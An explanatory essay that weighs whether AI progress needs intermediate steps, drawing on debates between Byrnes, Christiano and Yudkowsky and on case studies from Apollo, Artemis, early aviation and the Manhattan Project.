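The "first-step fallacy" is the mistake of taking any improvement in AI, however trivial, as evidence of progress towards real intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term in the 1960s, when AI researchers were making confident predictions from limited early results, and Dreyfus later took it up. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of people who imagine that AI is "inching along a continuum" towards real intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

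In Dreyfus's analogy, a monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the Moon. A tree 30 metres tall covers about one part in 13 million of the distance, and a taller tree covers more. But trees grow only so tall, and a monkey that practised on ever taller ones would never discover that it needed a rocket. Dreyfus's point is that a promising achievement may not be a real step towards the goal, which differs from Stanley and Lehman's point about deception, that the real steps may look unpromising.

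Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the same mistake in how people described later systems. Commentators called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, "a first step into cognitive systems", and some saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell thinks that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they tend to assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. Like Dreyfus, she identifies common sense as the obstacle they overlook.

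One example in her history is the expert systems of the 1980s, which companies built by asking specialists to write down the rules they used. These systems worked on some narrow problems but failed in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists also relied on everyday knowledge that nobody had written down. Adding rules improved the programs without bringing them much closer to general intelligence.

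Other first steps turned out to be real, even one whose accompanying forecast was wrong by half a century. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a very simple neural network, and The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious. The forecast was absurd, but Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of modern neural networks, which became dominant only after about 2010. GPT-3's successors have become far more capable using much the same basic method, so GPT-3 was a step towards the language models of 2026, whether or not language models lead to human-level AI.

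A milestone can still be weak evidence that a method will reach the goal. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the method were a dead end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a method has a 50% chance of leading to human-level AI. She expects it to reach a certain milestone 90% of the time if it does lead there and 60% of the time if it doesn't. After it reaches the milestone, she should raise her estimate to

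0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

If dead ends reach a milestone just as often as approaches that eventually succeed, reaching that milestone is not evidence that an approach will succeed. Mitchell gives a reason to think that dead ends reach many milestones. Tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, have often been easier for machines than things people do without thinking, such as walking along a crowded pavement. A task can therefore look like an advanced stage of intelligence simply because people find it difficult.

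Dreyfus and Mitchell object to counting achievements and treating the total as a measure of progress toward the goal. Hard goals can still have prerequisites. The Moon landing needed a powerful rocket, and Dreyfus and Mitchell both believe that human-level AI needs something like common sense. If anything, they think AI is missing more requirements than its enthusiasts believe.

### One insight instead of a series of steps

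The third view is the closest to the claim that AI developers can skip the middle stages. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which a single key insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into truly intelligent systems, taking AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two have very similar brains, and evolution had little time to add new parts, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Human ancestors evolved to chip stone tools and outwit each other, and the same brain was general enough for nuclear physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to the design of a mind can make it capable in many new areas at once.

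*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) develops a detailed version of this view. Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning system. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with brains of this one design invented farming, science and spacecraft. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning method with these powers must exist.

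He expects that once an AI based on this method can do anything impressive, developers will need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says that in *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. He expects it to take at most two calendar years. He thinks a single training run might take an AI from that point to superintelligence, and that the training might need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides.

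Byrnes argues that almost all of the difficulty comes before the new method looks useful. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful quickly, but he expects them to run into the limits of existing human knowledge. A system that learned more like a brain would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go well beyond it.

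The intermediate capabilities would still exist, at least briefly. During training, a system like AlphaZero plays at a beginner's level before it reaches an expert's. On Byrnes's account, the middle stages would happen inside a laboratory over days or weeks, rather than as a series of products over several years. The some-steps claim could then be true of the system's learning even if the public never saw the steps.

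The cortex is good evidence that such a learning method exists, but weaker evidence that people can find it without building lesser versions. Evolution produced a long series of simpler brains before ours. Humans also needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and tools, in addition to their brains, to invent spacecraft. Byrnes replies that once researchers broadly understand how the brain works, they could draw on some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers for the remaining details. That would work only if the papers contain the right details, which nobody can check until somebody has that broad understanding.

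He also does not argue in *Foom & Doom 1* for his premise that language models will never reach superintelligence, and says he could be wrong about it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander points out that language models still seem to improve as developers make them larger, whereas developers replaced earlier methods when making them larger stopped working.

### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known opponent of the single-insight view. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. He therefore expects very powerful AI to transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrives.

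Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy. As Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano answers the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution did not select for skill at science or industry. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they should find the useful intermediate versions that evolution skipped. He accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his general pattern.

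In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that people can always find some precursor if they look for one. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes were not working aeroplanes that were merely 80% slower. A precursor may have 95% of the technology and much less than 10% of the effect. Yudkowsky has found a real gap in Christiano's argument, which requires the slightly worse system to be nearly as useful. That is often true of commercial products but not of things that work only above a threshold.

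Byrnes concedes to Christiano that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, though he lists a few possible exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. But he argues that slow progress needs a cause. The new kind of AI would have to lack some ingredient that it could become impressive without, but that it needed for superintelligence and that took hundreds of person-years of work to supply, and he can't think of one. Christiano's supporters might answer that people often discover obstacles only when they reach them.

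Christiano's claim is about what will exist, not what is needed, though both sides sometimes discuss it as a dispute about prerequisites. Suppose that a team takes an average of five years to build a weak system and six to build a strong one, that the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, and that no team learns from another. If one team works on each system, the weak one comes first about 76% of the time. If 100 teams work on each, the first weak system beats the first strong one about 95% of the time. Competition makes the order nearly certain, but the weak system merely precedes the strong one, which never depends on it.

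Christiano could therefore be right that intermediate systems will come first even if Yudkowsky is right that a determined team could do without them. Their existence is enough to provide a warning before very powerful AI arrives, but they limit how early it could arrive only if developers need them.

### Where the sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about whether people can learn what they need without building lesser versions first. Vincenti and Petroski think that engineers learn some things only from trials and failures. Byrnes also expects researchers to experiment, but with small models that nobody outside the field would notice. A success on the first full-scale attempt, by people who had built nothing similar, would support his view. If large systems kept having problems that small models had not revealed, that would support Vincenti and Petroski.

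Another disagreement is about whether the order of steps depends on the goal or on the route taken to reach it. A language model can write a passable essay long before it can run a company, because it has learned from millions of essays. Byrnes's brain-like system might be unable to do either until shortly before it could do both. If he is right, milestones from the history of language models are little help in predicting when a different route will succeed.

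People also disagree about whether anyone can name the steps beforehand. Hassabis has named the abilities he considers essential, whereas Stanley and Lehman would expect some of the important steps to look unrelated to intelligence. A history can't settle this, because its author already knows which steps mattered. A fair test needs lists that people wrote in advance, including the ones that turned out wrong.

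Finally, people who agree that the steps are necessary can disagree about how quickly developers will take them. Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the release of ChatGPT. Developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have enormous data centres, so a new method could get the computing power it needed almost at once. Steps that took years for language models might then take months for their successor, even if it had to go through every one.

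## What crewed spaceflight shows

Before two astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969, NASA had flown crews 20 times: six times in Project Mercury, ten in Project Gemini and four in Apollo. People who think that hard goals require stages often cite this sequence. But NASA also skipped steps that its own engineers had wanted, and the Soviet Union tried to reach the Moon with a different set of tests. These cases provide a few rough tests of what happens when a step is removed.

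### What Mercury and Gemini taught

A Mercury capsule carried one person, who could turn it to face any direction but couldn't change its orbit except by coming home. The crewed flights ran from May 1961 to May 1963 and answered basic questions, such as whether someone could see, swallow and work while weightless and then survive the return. When the automatic controls failed on the last flight, Gordon Cooper lined up the capsule by hand. NASA also built a worldwide network of tracking stations and learned to run a flight from a control room, and Apollo relied on both. Yuri Gagarin had already shown that a person could survive spaceflight when he orbited the Earth three weeks before the first crewed American flight.

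Gemini carried two people and could change its orbit, so its crews could practise rendezvous, which means bringing two spacecraft together. James McDivitt made the first attempt on Gemini 4 in June 1965. He pointed his craft at the spent upper stage of his own rocket and fired the thrusters, much as a pilot would close in on another aircraft, but he could not catch it. Speeding up puts a craft into a larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. After a small increase in speed Δv in a circular orbit with period T, the craft arrives one orbit later behind where it would have been by about

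3 × Δv × T.

In a 90-minute orbit, speeding up by one metre per second costs about 16 kilometres.

Physicists had understood this for centuries, and NASA's planners knew the equations, but the planners still needed a procedure that a crew could carry out with a radar, a small computer and limited fuel. Six months later, Walter Schirra brought Gemini 6 to within about 30 centimetres of Gemini 7.

Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in March 1966, when they joined Gemini 8 to an uncrewed target. One of Gemini's thrusters soon stuck on, and the joined craft began to roll. The crew blamed the target and undocked. This made the spin worse, until Gemini was turning about once a second. Armstrong stopped it with the thrusters meant for re-entry, and they came home early. Three later flights also docked. Gemini 11 caught its target on the first orbit, about an hour and a half after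 launch, to imitate a lander coming up from the Moon.

The long Gemini flights gave doctors the evidence they needed that astronauts could safely spend as long in space as a lunar mission required. Gemini 5 lasted eight days and Gemini 7 lasted 14, with no serious harm to either crew. Apollo 11, the first landing mission, took just over eight days, so Gemini 5 alone had nearly matched its length. The longest lunar mission, Apollo 17, took under 13 days.

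The spacewalks are a weaker case for a necessary intermediate step. Ed White floated outside Gemini 4 for about 20 minutes and made it look easy. A year later, Eugene Cernan had work to do outside Gemini 9. Every push turned his body the other way, and he overheated until his visor fogged. Buzz Aldrin practised underwater before Gemini 12, had footholds and handrails on the craft, and worked outside for more than five hours over three outings with little trouble. But astronauts on the Moon stood on the ground, in a sixth of Earth's gravity, and wore a suit and backpack that NASA first tried in space on Apollo 9. The landing needed the floating skills mainly in case the tunnel between the two ships was blocked and the crew had to climb across the outside.

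Very little of Gemini's hardware went into Apollo. The two craft had different docking mechanisms, computers and fuel cell designs. In November 1961, shortly before it approved Gemini, NASA had already picked the company that would build the main Apollo ship. Gemini mainly contributed knowledge, much of it in people's heads. All three members of the Apollo 11 crew had flown on Gemini.

### Why the landing needed docking

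The Apollo route, in which a small lander went down from a main ship in lunar orbit, made docking necessary because it left the way home in orbit. A rough calculation shows why NASA was willing to accept that. To change its speed by Δv, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed v must start with

e^(Δv / v)

times the mass it ends with. Going down from lunar orbit and back up again took about 4 kilometres per second in all, and the lander's exhaust left at about 3.05. The ratio is about 3.7, so each kilogram that made the round trip needed about 2.7 kilograms of propellant, even before counting bigger tanks and engines.

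The command module, the cone that brought the crew back through the atmosphere, weighed about 5.6 tonnes. Taking it down to the Moon's surface and back up would have taken about 15 tonnes of propellant, roughly the weight of the entire lunar module. A ship that landed whole would also have had to carry down the fuel for the trip back to Earth.

The route NASA chose for Apollo required crews to dock twice. On the way out, the main ship turned round and pulled the lander off the top of the rocket. On the way back, the lander's two crew members had to rejoin the main ship in lunar orbit, and a failure there could have killed them. A failed docking was therefore more dangerous than on the assembly route, where it would have happened in Earth orbit and ended the mission with the crew a short trip from home.

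NASA approved Gemini seven months before it settled on this route. Rendezvous would be useful on two of the three routes under discussion, so Gemini was already a sensible bet.

The Moon landing required somebody to have worked out docking, but Gemini wasn't the only way to do that. Apollo crews could have practised docking on extra flights in Earth orbit, though that would probably have taken time the programme didn't have. Docking could also be worked out without astronauts, as the Soviet Union showed in October 1967 when it docked two spacecraft with nobody aboard.

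### Flying every stage at once

Wernher von Braun's team in Huntsville, Alabama, designed the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that sent Apollo to the Moon. They meant to test it one stage at a time, as they had tested earlier rockets. The first flight would have a working first stage with dummy stages on top, and later flights would add a working second stage and then a working third. They had flown the smaller Saturn I four times with dummy upper stages before they gave it a working second stage.

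George Mueller took over NASA's crewed program in September 1963, and two of his staff told him that the chance of landing on the Moon by 1970 was about one in ten. In October he replaced the existing plan with "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages working and an Apollo spacecraft on top.

Von Braun's engineers objected that a rocket with so many untried parts might fail before most of them had been used. The cause would also be harder to find, and a first-stage failure would destroy two good upper stages. Von Braun later wrote that the idea "sounded reckless", but Mueller persuaded him. One argument against dummy stages was that water is much denser than liquid hydrogen. A water-filled dummy would therefore be far shorter than the real stage, which would change how the rocket bent and how air flowed around it. Engineers could fix that by using full-sized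 tanks filled with hydrogen, but then they would have little reason not to fire the stage.

A simple model shows what Mueller stood to gain. Suppose that each stage hides at most one fault, that a flight reveals the fault in the lowest faulty stage, and that engineers always find and repair it before the next flight. If there are f faults in total, then

- stage-by-stage testing takes 3 + f flights to get one complete success;
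- all-up testing takes 1 + f.

All-up testing saves two flights however many faults there are, but it loses more hardware when something goes wrong. It also depends heavily on the assumption that engineers can tell what failed. If they can't, they may lose one rocket after another without fixing the fault.

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, on the Apollo 4 mission. All three stages worked, and the third restarted in orbit, as it would have to on a trip to the Moon. The spacecraft then re-entered the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres per second, to test its heat shield at close to the speed of a lunar return. A version of the third stage had already flown on the smaller Saturn IB, but the first and second stages had not flown before.

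The second flight, Apollo 6, in April 1968, went much worse. The first stage shook lengthwise for about half a minute, an effect called pogo. Two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, one because of a broken fuel line and the other because crossed wires sent the shutdown command to the wrong engine. The third stage then failed to restart. The first flight's complete success had not shown that the rocket was free of faults, so the model above is too optimistic.

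NASA fixed the faults, tested the fixes on the ground, and put a crew on the next Saturn V. Under the old plan, the third flight might have been the first with all its stages working.

### What the test stands supplied

Mueller's decision cut out flights, but engineers still tested the Saturn V extensively on the ground. Before each rocket flew, they bolted its stages to test stands and ran the engines. The F-1 engine, which powered the first stage, tended to develop violent pressure waves that could destroy it in a fraction of a second. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to start the waves on purpose, and changed the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the waves died out on their own. This took about 2,000 full-scale firings, far more tests than the program could have carried out by flying rockets.

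Some of the losses also happened on test stands, where a second stage burst in May 1966 and a third stage exploded in January 1967. These tests provided some of the knowledge that the cautious plan would have gained from flights. The all-up decision is therefore evidence that a landing didn't need those flights, but not that it could have succeeded without the knowledge.

Ground tests had limits too, as the broken fuel line on Apollo 6 shows. The line fed the engine's igniter and had a flexible section. On a test stand, the line was cold enough to turn the air around it to liquid, and the liquid air damped its vibrations. Space has no air, so the line vibrated until it broke. When engineers repeated the test in a vacuum chamber, the lines failed as well. They could have run this test before the flight, but nobody knew there was a reason to, which is what Vincenti and Petroski would expect.

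Earlier successes could also mislead. Crews on sixteen successful Mercury and Gemini flights had breathed pure oxygen without a fire, and NASA kept the practice for Apollo. In January 1967, a fire in the oxygen-filled cabin killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch pad rehearsal that NASA had not classed as hazardous. NASA only then rebuilt the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air used on the pad.

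### The Soviet rocket

The Soviet N1 is the closest comparison. It was about as large as the Saturn V, and its builders also flew it complete from the start. However, they never fired the whole first stage on the ground, because they had saved time and money by not building a big enough test stand. The stage had 30 engines, and some of the valves worked only once, so an engine that had been fired could not then fly. The builders fired a sample from each batch and flew the rest without firing them first.

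All four launches failed while the first stage was still burning.

| Launch | Time until failure | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 February 1969 | About 69 seconds | Fire broke out in the tail, and the control system shut down every engine |
| 3 July 1969 | Around lift-off | An engine's oxygen pump exploded; the rocket fell back and wrecked the pad |
| 26 June 1971 | About 50 seconds | The rocket rolled faster than it could correct |
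| 23 November 1972 | About 107 seconds | The stage exploded just after a planned shutdown of its six central engines |

If each of the thirty engines had a 1% chance of failing badly enough to wreck the rocket, and the engines failed independently, the stage would be lost 26% of the time. With the Saturn V's five engines, the figure would be 5%. Testing engines one at a time can't reveal how they affect each other through shared pipes and vibration, which seems to have mattered in at least two of these failures. Firing the whole stage on a test stand would probably have caught some of the problems, though perhaps not the roll, because a stand holds the stage still.

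In terms of the earlier model, each N1 flight revealed something, but the first stage had far more than one fault. The builders used up four rockets without learning whether the upper stages worked in flight.

This compares only two programs, and they differed in many other ways. The Soviet program started later and had less money, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966. Still, both programs skipped the stage-by-stage flights, but the Soviet program also skipped the full ground firing, and its moon rocket never reached orbit. That fits the view that, for the landing, having the knowledge mattered more than how engineers got it.

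### Going to the Moon out of order

By 1967 NASA had planned a sequence of mission types, labelled A to G. A and B were uncrewed tests. C was a crewed flight of the main ship in low Earth orbit, D added the lander, and E repeated this in a much higher orbit. F was a rehearsal in lunar orbit, and G was the landing.

In the summer of 1968, the lander was behind schedule, so George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, suggested that NASA send the main ship to the Moon without it. There were also signs that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. NASA flew mission C as Apollo 7 in October, and in December Apollo 8 carried three people into lunar orbit on the first Saturn V to carry a crew. Apollo 9 then tested the lander in Earth orbit, and NASA dropped mission E.

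Two apparent requirements in the planned sequence of Apollo missions turned out to be optional. Astronauts could fly to the Moon before a crew had tested the lander near Earth, and nobody needed to test the lander in a high orbit. For the landing, NASA still used what it learned from Apollo 8, including how to navigate to the Moon and how the Moon's uneven gravity disturbs an orbit.

Skipping ahead made Apollo 8 riskier because, without a lander, it had no spare engine. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using the lander's engine and supplies. The same accident on Apollo 8 would almost certainly have killed its crew. Apollo 8's success shows that the order could change, but one success is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

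Low had been more cautious about stages nine years earlier. In 1959, as NASA's head of crewed flight, he advised a planning committee to adopt a lunar landing as the long-range goal but to put proper emphasis on intermediate steps, because that would be "easier to sell". His argument was about support dependence, since the steps would keep politicians paying whether or not the engineers needed them.

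Events proved him only partly right. President Kennedy asked Congress to support the Moon landing itself in May 1961, 20 days after Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, the first by an American. Shepard's success and fear of the Soviet Union helped win support, but Congress didn't wait for the remaining intermediate steps. From then on, much of the support for those steps came from the goal of landing, which was the reason to pay for Gemini.

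The table sorts the steps by their relation to the landing. The last column is a judgement about each step, since the events of the 1960s can't be repeated to test it.

| Step | Relation to the landing | Another way to get the same thing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | Knowledge and support | Partly from Soviet flights; the rest from early Gemini flights |
| Gemini rendezvous and docking | Knowledge, on the chosen route only | Extra Apollo flights or uncrewed craft |
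| Gemini's long flights | Knowledge | Apollo 7, which lasted nearly 11 days |
| Gemini spacewalks | Mostly mere precedence, with some knowledge for emergencies | Apollo 9 |
| Saturn IB flights | Component (the third stage) and knowledge | First flight of that stage on a Saturn V |
| Firing whole stages on the ground | Knowledge | Test flights, at a much higher cost |
| Apollo 8 | Knowledge | A longer Apollo 10 |
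| Lander tests on Apollo 9 and 10 | Knowledge | A landing attempt with an almost untried lander |

Most of these steps look as if they could have been skipped individually. Skipping several together would have been harder, because most of the alternatives would have left more to test on a later flight.

### Artemis and the number of firsts

NASA recently faced this problem in planning its return to the Moon. Its Artemis program uses a capsule called Orion to carry astronauts and a lander supplied by a private company. Until February 2026, NASA planned to land astronauts on the flight after Artemis II, which took a crew around the Moon that April. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that an independent safety panel criticised this plan as a "stacking of firsts". The mission would have combined a new lander, new spacesuits, complicated docking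 and a landing near the lunar south pole. The panel concluded that NASA could not fly it with appropriate margins of safety.

Two days after the panel's report came out, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, turned Artemis III into a docking test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program*, he said he agreed with every point the panel had raised but thought they were all fairly obvious.

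As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a landing depends on eight new things, each with an independent 95% chance of working. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If an earlier flight tries four of them near Earth and this raises each of the four to 99%, the chance of a failure on the landing drops to about 22%. The earlier flight has a 19% chance of a failure, so the extra mission doesn't make failure less likely overall, but it moves some of the risk near Earth, where the crew can get home quickly. The same pattern holds whenever people learn something from a trial.

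Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said that each step should achieve something worthwhile but be "not so big that we take unnecessary risk", given the lessons of earlier flights. This rule is reasonable, but it doesn't define how big is too big, so both Mueller and the engineers who disagreed with him could have accepted it in 1963.

"We didn't go right to Apollo 11," Isaacman said, according to Aerospace America, pointing to Mercury, Gemini and the early Apollo flights. He is right, and the new Artemis III does resemble Apollo 9. But that history also includes a crew flying to the Moon on a type of rocket that had malfunctioned on its previous flight.

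Isaacman also had a reason that the Apollo engineers didn't. Artemis has flown about once every three years, and he argues that skills fade over gaps that long. NASA first docked two spacecraft in 1966 and last landed people on the Moon in 1972, yet it has to practise for both again. A program may have to repeat a stage it has already completed if the people who knew how to do it have left.

NASA published the plan for Artemis III in October 2026. The flight has three launches and should last 14 days:

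1. Blue Origin launches a test version of its Blue Moon lander, which can wait in orbit for up to 30 days.
2. Orion follows some days later with four astronauts. They dock with Blue Moon, go aboard and spend about two days checking its cabin, controls and life support.
3. SpaceX launches a test version of Starship. Orion docks with it for up to two hours, but the crew stay out of it.
4. Orion spends up to five more days on other tests and then comes home.

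Both docking tests provide knowledge for the landing. The lander tests also try out components, since the Blue Moon test craft uses many of the systems planned for the real lander. Whichever lander NASA picks will have to dock with Orion, just as the Apollo route required docking.

Refuelling in space, by contrast, is a prerequisite only on Starship's route to the Moon, much as docking was a prerequisite on only some of the routes in 1962. Beckinger (2026), in *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*, describes a Starship plan in which tanker flights would fill a depot in Earth orbit, the depot would fill the lander, and the lander would then dock with Orion and push it to the Moon. Blue Origin has dropped refuelling from its plan for the first crewed landing and will instead use three extra rocket stages to send its lander.

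Nobody seems sure how much refuelling Starship needs. A member of NASA's safety panel said in October that the panel had heard a figure of 22 launches. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that was wrong and put the number at six to eight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The propellants have to stay extremely cold, and some boil away while the depot waits for the next tanker, so more launches are needed if the tankers launch slowly. No one has yet transferred such propellants between two craft in orbit, but SpaceX plans to try in early 2027.

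Many of the firsts have moved to Artemis IV, and the panel is now worried about that mission. NASA requires each company to land once without a crew and then restart an engine, but not to fly the lander back to orbit. Apollo tested part of that return before its first landing, when the Apollo 10 crew flew the lander's upper half from low over the Moon back to the main ship.

All this is evidence of how NASA and its advisers judge the risk, but it doesn't yet show that the extra step was needed, because Artemis III hasn't flown. Even a successful landing afterwards wouldn't show that, since the original plan might have worked too. The best evidence would be the discovery in Earth orbit of a serious fault that ground tests had missed.

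*When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?* gives a target of the third quarter of 2027 for Artemis III, along with NASA's list of what Starship should do first. The list puts catching the newest version of the booster, the lower half of the rocket, before catching the ship, the upper half. On 14 November 2026, SpaceX caught a ship at its launch tower after 14 orbits, according to Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026). The booster from that flight did not make it back, so SpaceX caught the ship first, the reverse of the list's order. Neither catch is strictly necessary for a Moon landing, but reusing rockets helps by making a long series of tanker flights more affordable.

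Blue Moon's route avoids refuelling, but it depends on the New Glenn rocket, which currently can't fly. New Glenn exploded during an engine test in May and destroyed its launch pad. TecnoAndroid's *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* gives 22 January 2027 as the earliest provisional date for the rocket's return to flight.

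## What other engineering programmes show

Spaceflight is only one field, and NASA had more money than most projects get. The first aeroplane and the first atomic bombs came from very different programmes. The questions about each intermediate step are what people learned from it and whether they could have learned it another way.

### Two routes to the aeroplane

Wilbur and Orville Wright tried out their ideas on a kite in 1899 and then built a new glider each year from 1900 to 1902. The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had expected. Engineers at the time calculated lift as

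L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a fixed number. They had long used 0.005 for k. The Wrights worked out that it should be about 0.0033, which on its own cuts the predicted lift by a third. They also built a small wind tunnel at home in Ohio and measured the lift on about 200 miniature wings in a couple of months. Testing that many shapes on full-sized gliders would have taken them decades.

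The 1902 glider had the lift the Wrights wanted, but it had a fault they had not found in the wind tunnel. They steered by twisting the wings, and this sometimes made the glider swing the wrong way and slide into the sand. They fixed this by making the tail rudder movable, and flew hundreds of glides that autumn. Their powered aeroplane of December 1903 used the same controls.

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, began with engines. In 1896 two of his unpiloted steam-powered models, with wings about four metres across, flew a kilometre or more. The War Department gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a person. He flew a quarter-size model of the new craft but never built a piloted glider, and his pilot, Charles Manly, had never flown anything. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the full-size craft, which fell straight into the Potomac. On 8 December,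 nine days before the Wrights' first powered flight, it broke up as it left the catapult, and Manly nearly drowned.

Langley's craft never flew long enough to test its pilot, so we can't conclude that he failed because he skipped gliders. Langley blamed the catapult, while others blamed a weak frame. A frame that is strong enough in a model can fail at full size. If every dimension is four times as large, the craft weighs 64 times as much but each strut's cross-section is only 16 times as large, so the material has to bear four times the stress. Launching the full-size craft without a pilot would probably have revealed either problem.

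Langley also worked in intermediate steps. He learned from his models that an engine and wings could keep a machine in the air. But he designed them to stay level on their own, so he learned little about how a person might control one. The Wrights had decided early that control was the hardest part, and they chose steps that would help them learn about it.

Later pilots learned control without years on gliders. Louis Blériot taught himself in powered machines, crashed several, and flew across the English Channel in 1909. By then he had watched Wilbur Wright fly, and his aeroplane, like Wright's, steered by twisting its wings. So people could skip the gliding stage once somebody else had been through it, but it's less clear that the Wrights could have skipped it.

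### Three reactors and two bombs

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, worked on two materials at once. Engineers had to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and make plutonium in a nuclear reactor. Atoms of both materials can split when a neutron hits them. This process, called fission, releases more neutrons that can split more atoms. Of the two types of bomb, only the plutonium bomb required engineers to build a reactor first.

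Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The stack of graphite and uranium ran at about half a watt and proved that people could start and control a chain reaction. This can't have surprised Fermi much, because he had already measured about 30 smaller stacks, in which the reaction died away, and used the results to predict almost exactly how many layers the full stack would need. The reactor may have mattered as much for winning support. Crawford Greenewalt was watching, and he worked for DuPont, the chemical company that the army wanted to build its plutonium plants.

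The next reactor, X-10 in Tennessee, started in November 1943 and made grams of plutonium. Until then physicists had only had specks, which they made in particle accelerators called cyclotrons. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group at the Los Alamos laboratory measured the new plutonium's rate of spontaneous fission, in which atoms split without being hit by a neutron. The rate was about five times as high as in the cyclotron plutonium. Plutonium in a reactor is exposed to far more neutrons, and some atoms absorb an extra one and become plutonium-240, which splits by itself much more readily.

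This ruled out the bomb that Los Alamos had planned, a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. As the pieces come together, there is a brief period when a chain reaction can start but a full explosion can't yet happen. If a stray neutron starts the reaction then, the bomb blows itself apart and releases little energy. If stray neutrons appear at an average rate r and the period lasts for a time t, the chance of this failure is

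1 − e^(−rt).

Suppose, as an invented example, that r × t is 0.1 for cyclotron plutonium, so the bomb would fail about 10% of the time. At five times the rate it would fail 39% of the time, and at 25 times the rate, 92%. The much more powerful reactors planned for Hanford, in Washington State, would make plutonium with even more spontaneous fission than X-10's. No practical gun was fast enough, so the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944 and concentrated on implosion. This method uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, which takes much less time than firing a gun.

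Los Alamos could have learned about the plutonium-240 problem without the X-10 reactor, but the other ways were slower or harder. Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium, had warned in 1943 that plutonium-240 might be a problem. Physicists could have tried exposing a cyclotron sample to more neutrons, though such a tiny amount would have been difficult to measure. Otherwise, Los Alamos would have found out from Hanford's plutonium, which began to arrive in February 1945. The implosion bomb was ready about a year after the July 1944 decision, so without X-10 the bomb would probably have come months later.

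Engineers designed Hanford's first reactor to run at 250 megawatts, while X-10 ran at a few. The Hanford reactor started in September 1944 and ran for some hours, then unexpectedly began to lose power and gradually stopped. The next day it ran again, then lost power again. The physicist John Wheeler worked out that fission was producing iodine-135, which turns into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely well, so it stopped the reaction until enough of it had decayed.

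The effect depends on the neutron flux, φ, which is the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second. Let φ₀ be the flux at which a xenon atom is as likely to absorb a neutron as to decay. Once the xenon has built up, its effect as a share of the maximum is

φ / (φ + φ₀).

The share is 75% at three times φ₀ but only about 5% at a twentieth of φ₀. A share that small is easy to overlook, so a small reactor could run well for months without anyone having a reason to suspect xenon.

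Even so, people could have found the problem without building Hanford. After hearing the news, physicists near Chicago ran a small heavy-water reactor at full power for longer than usual and saw the same effect. As with the fuel line on Apollo 6, they could have done the test earlier but had no particular reason to. Hanford recovered because DuPont had added about 500 fuel channels, as a margin for error, to the 1,500 or so that the physicists had asked for. With fuel in the extra channels, the reactor could keep running in spite of the xenon. Spare capacity can partly substitute for an intermediate step, because a designer can include it without knowing what will go wrong.

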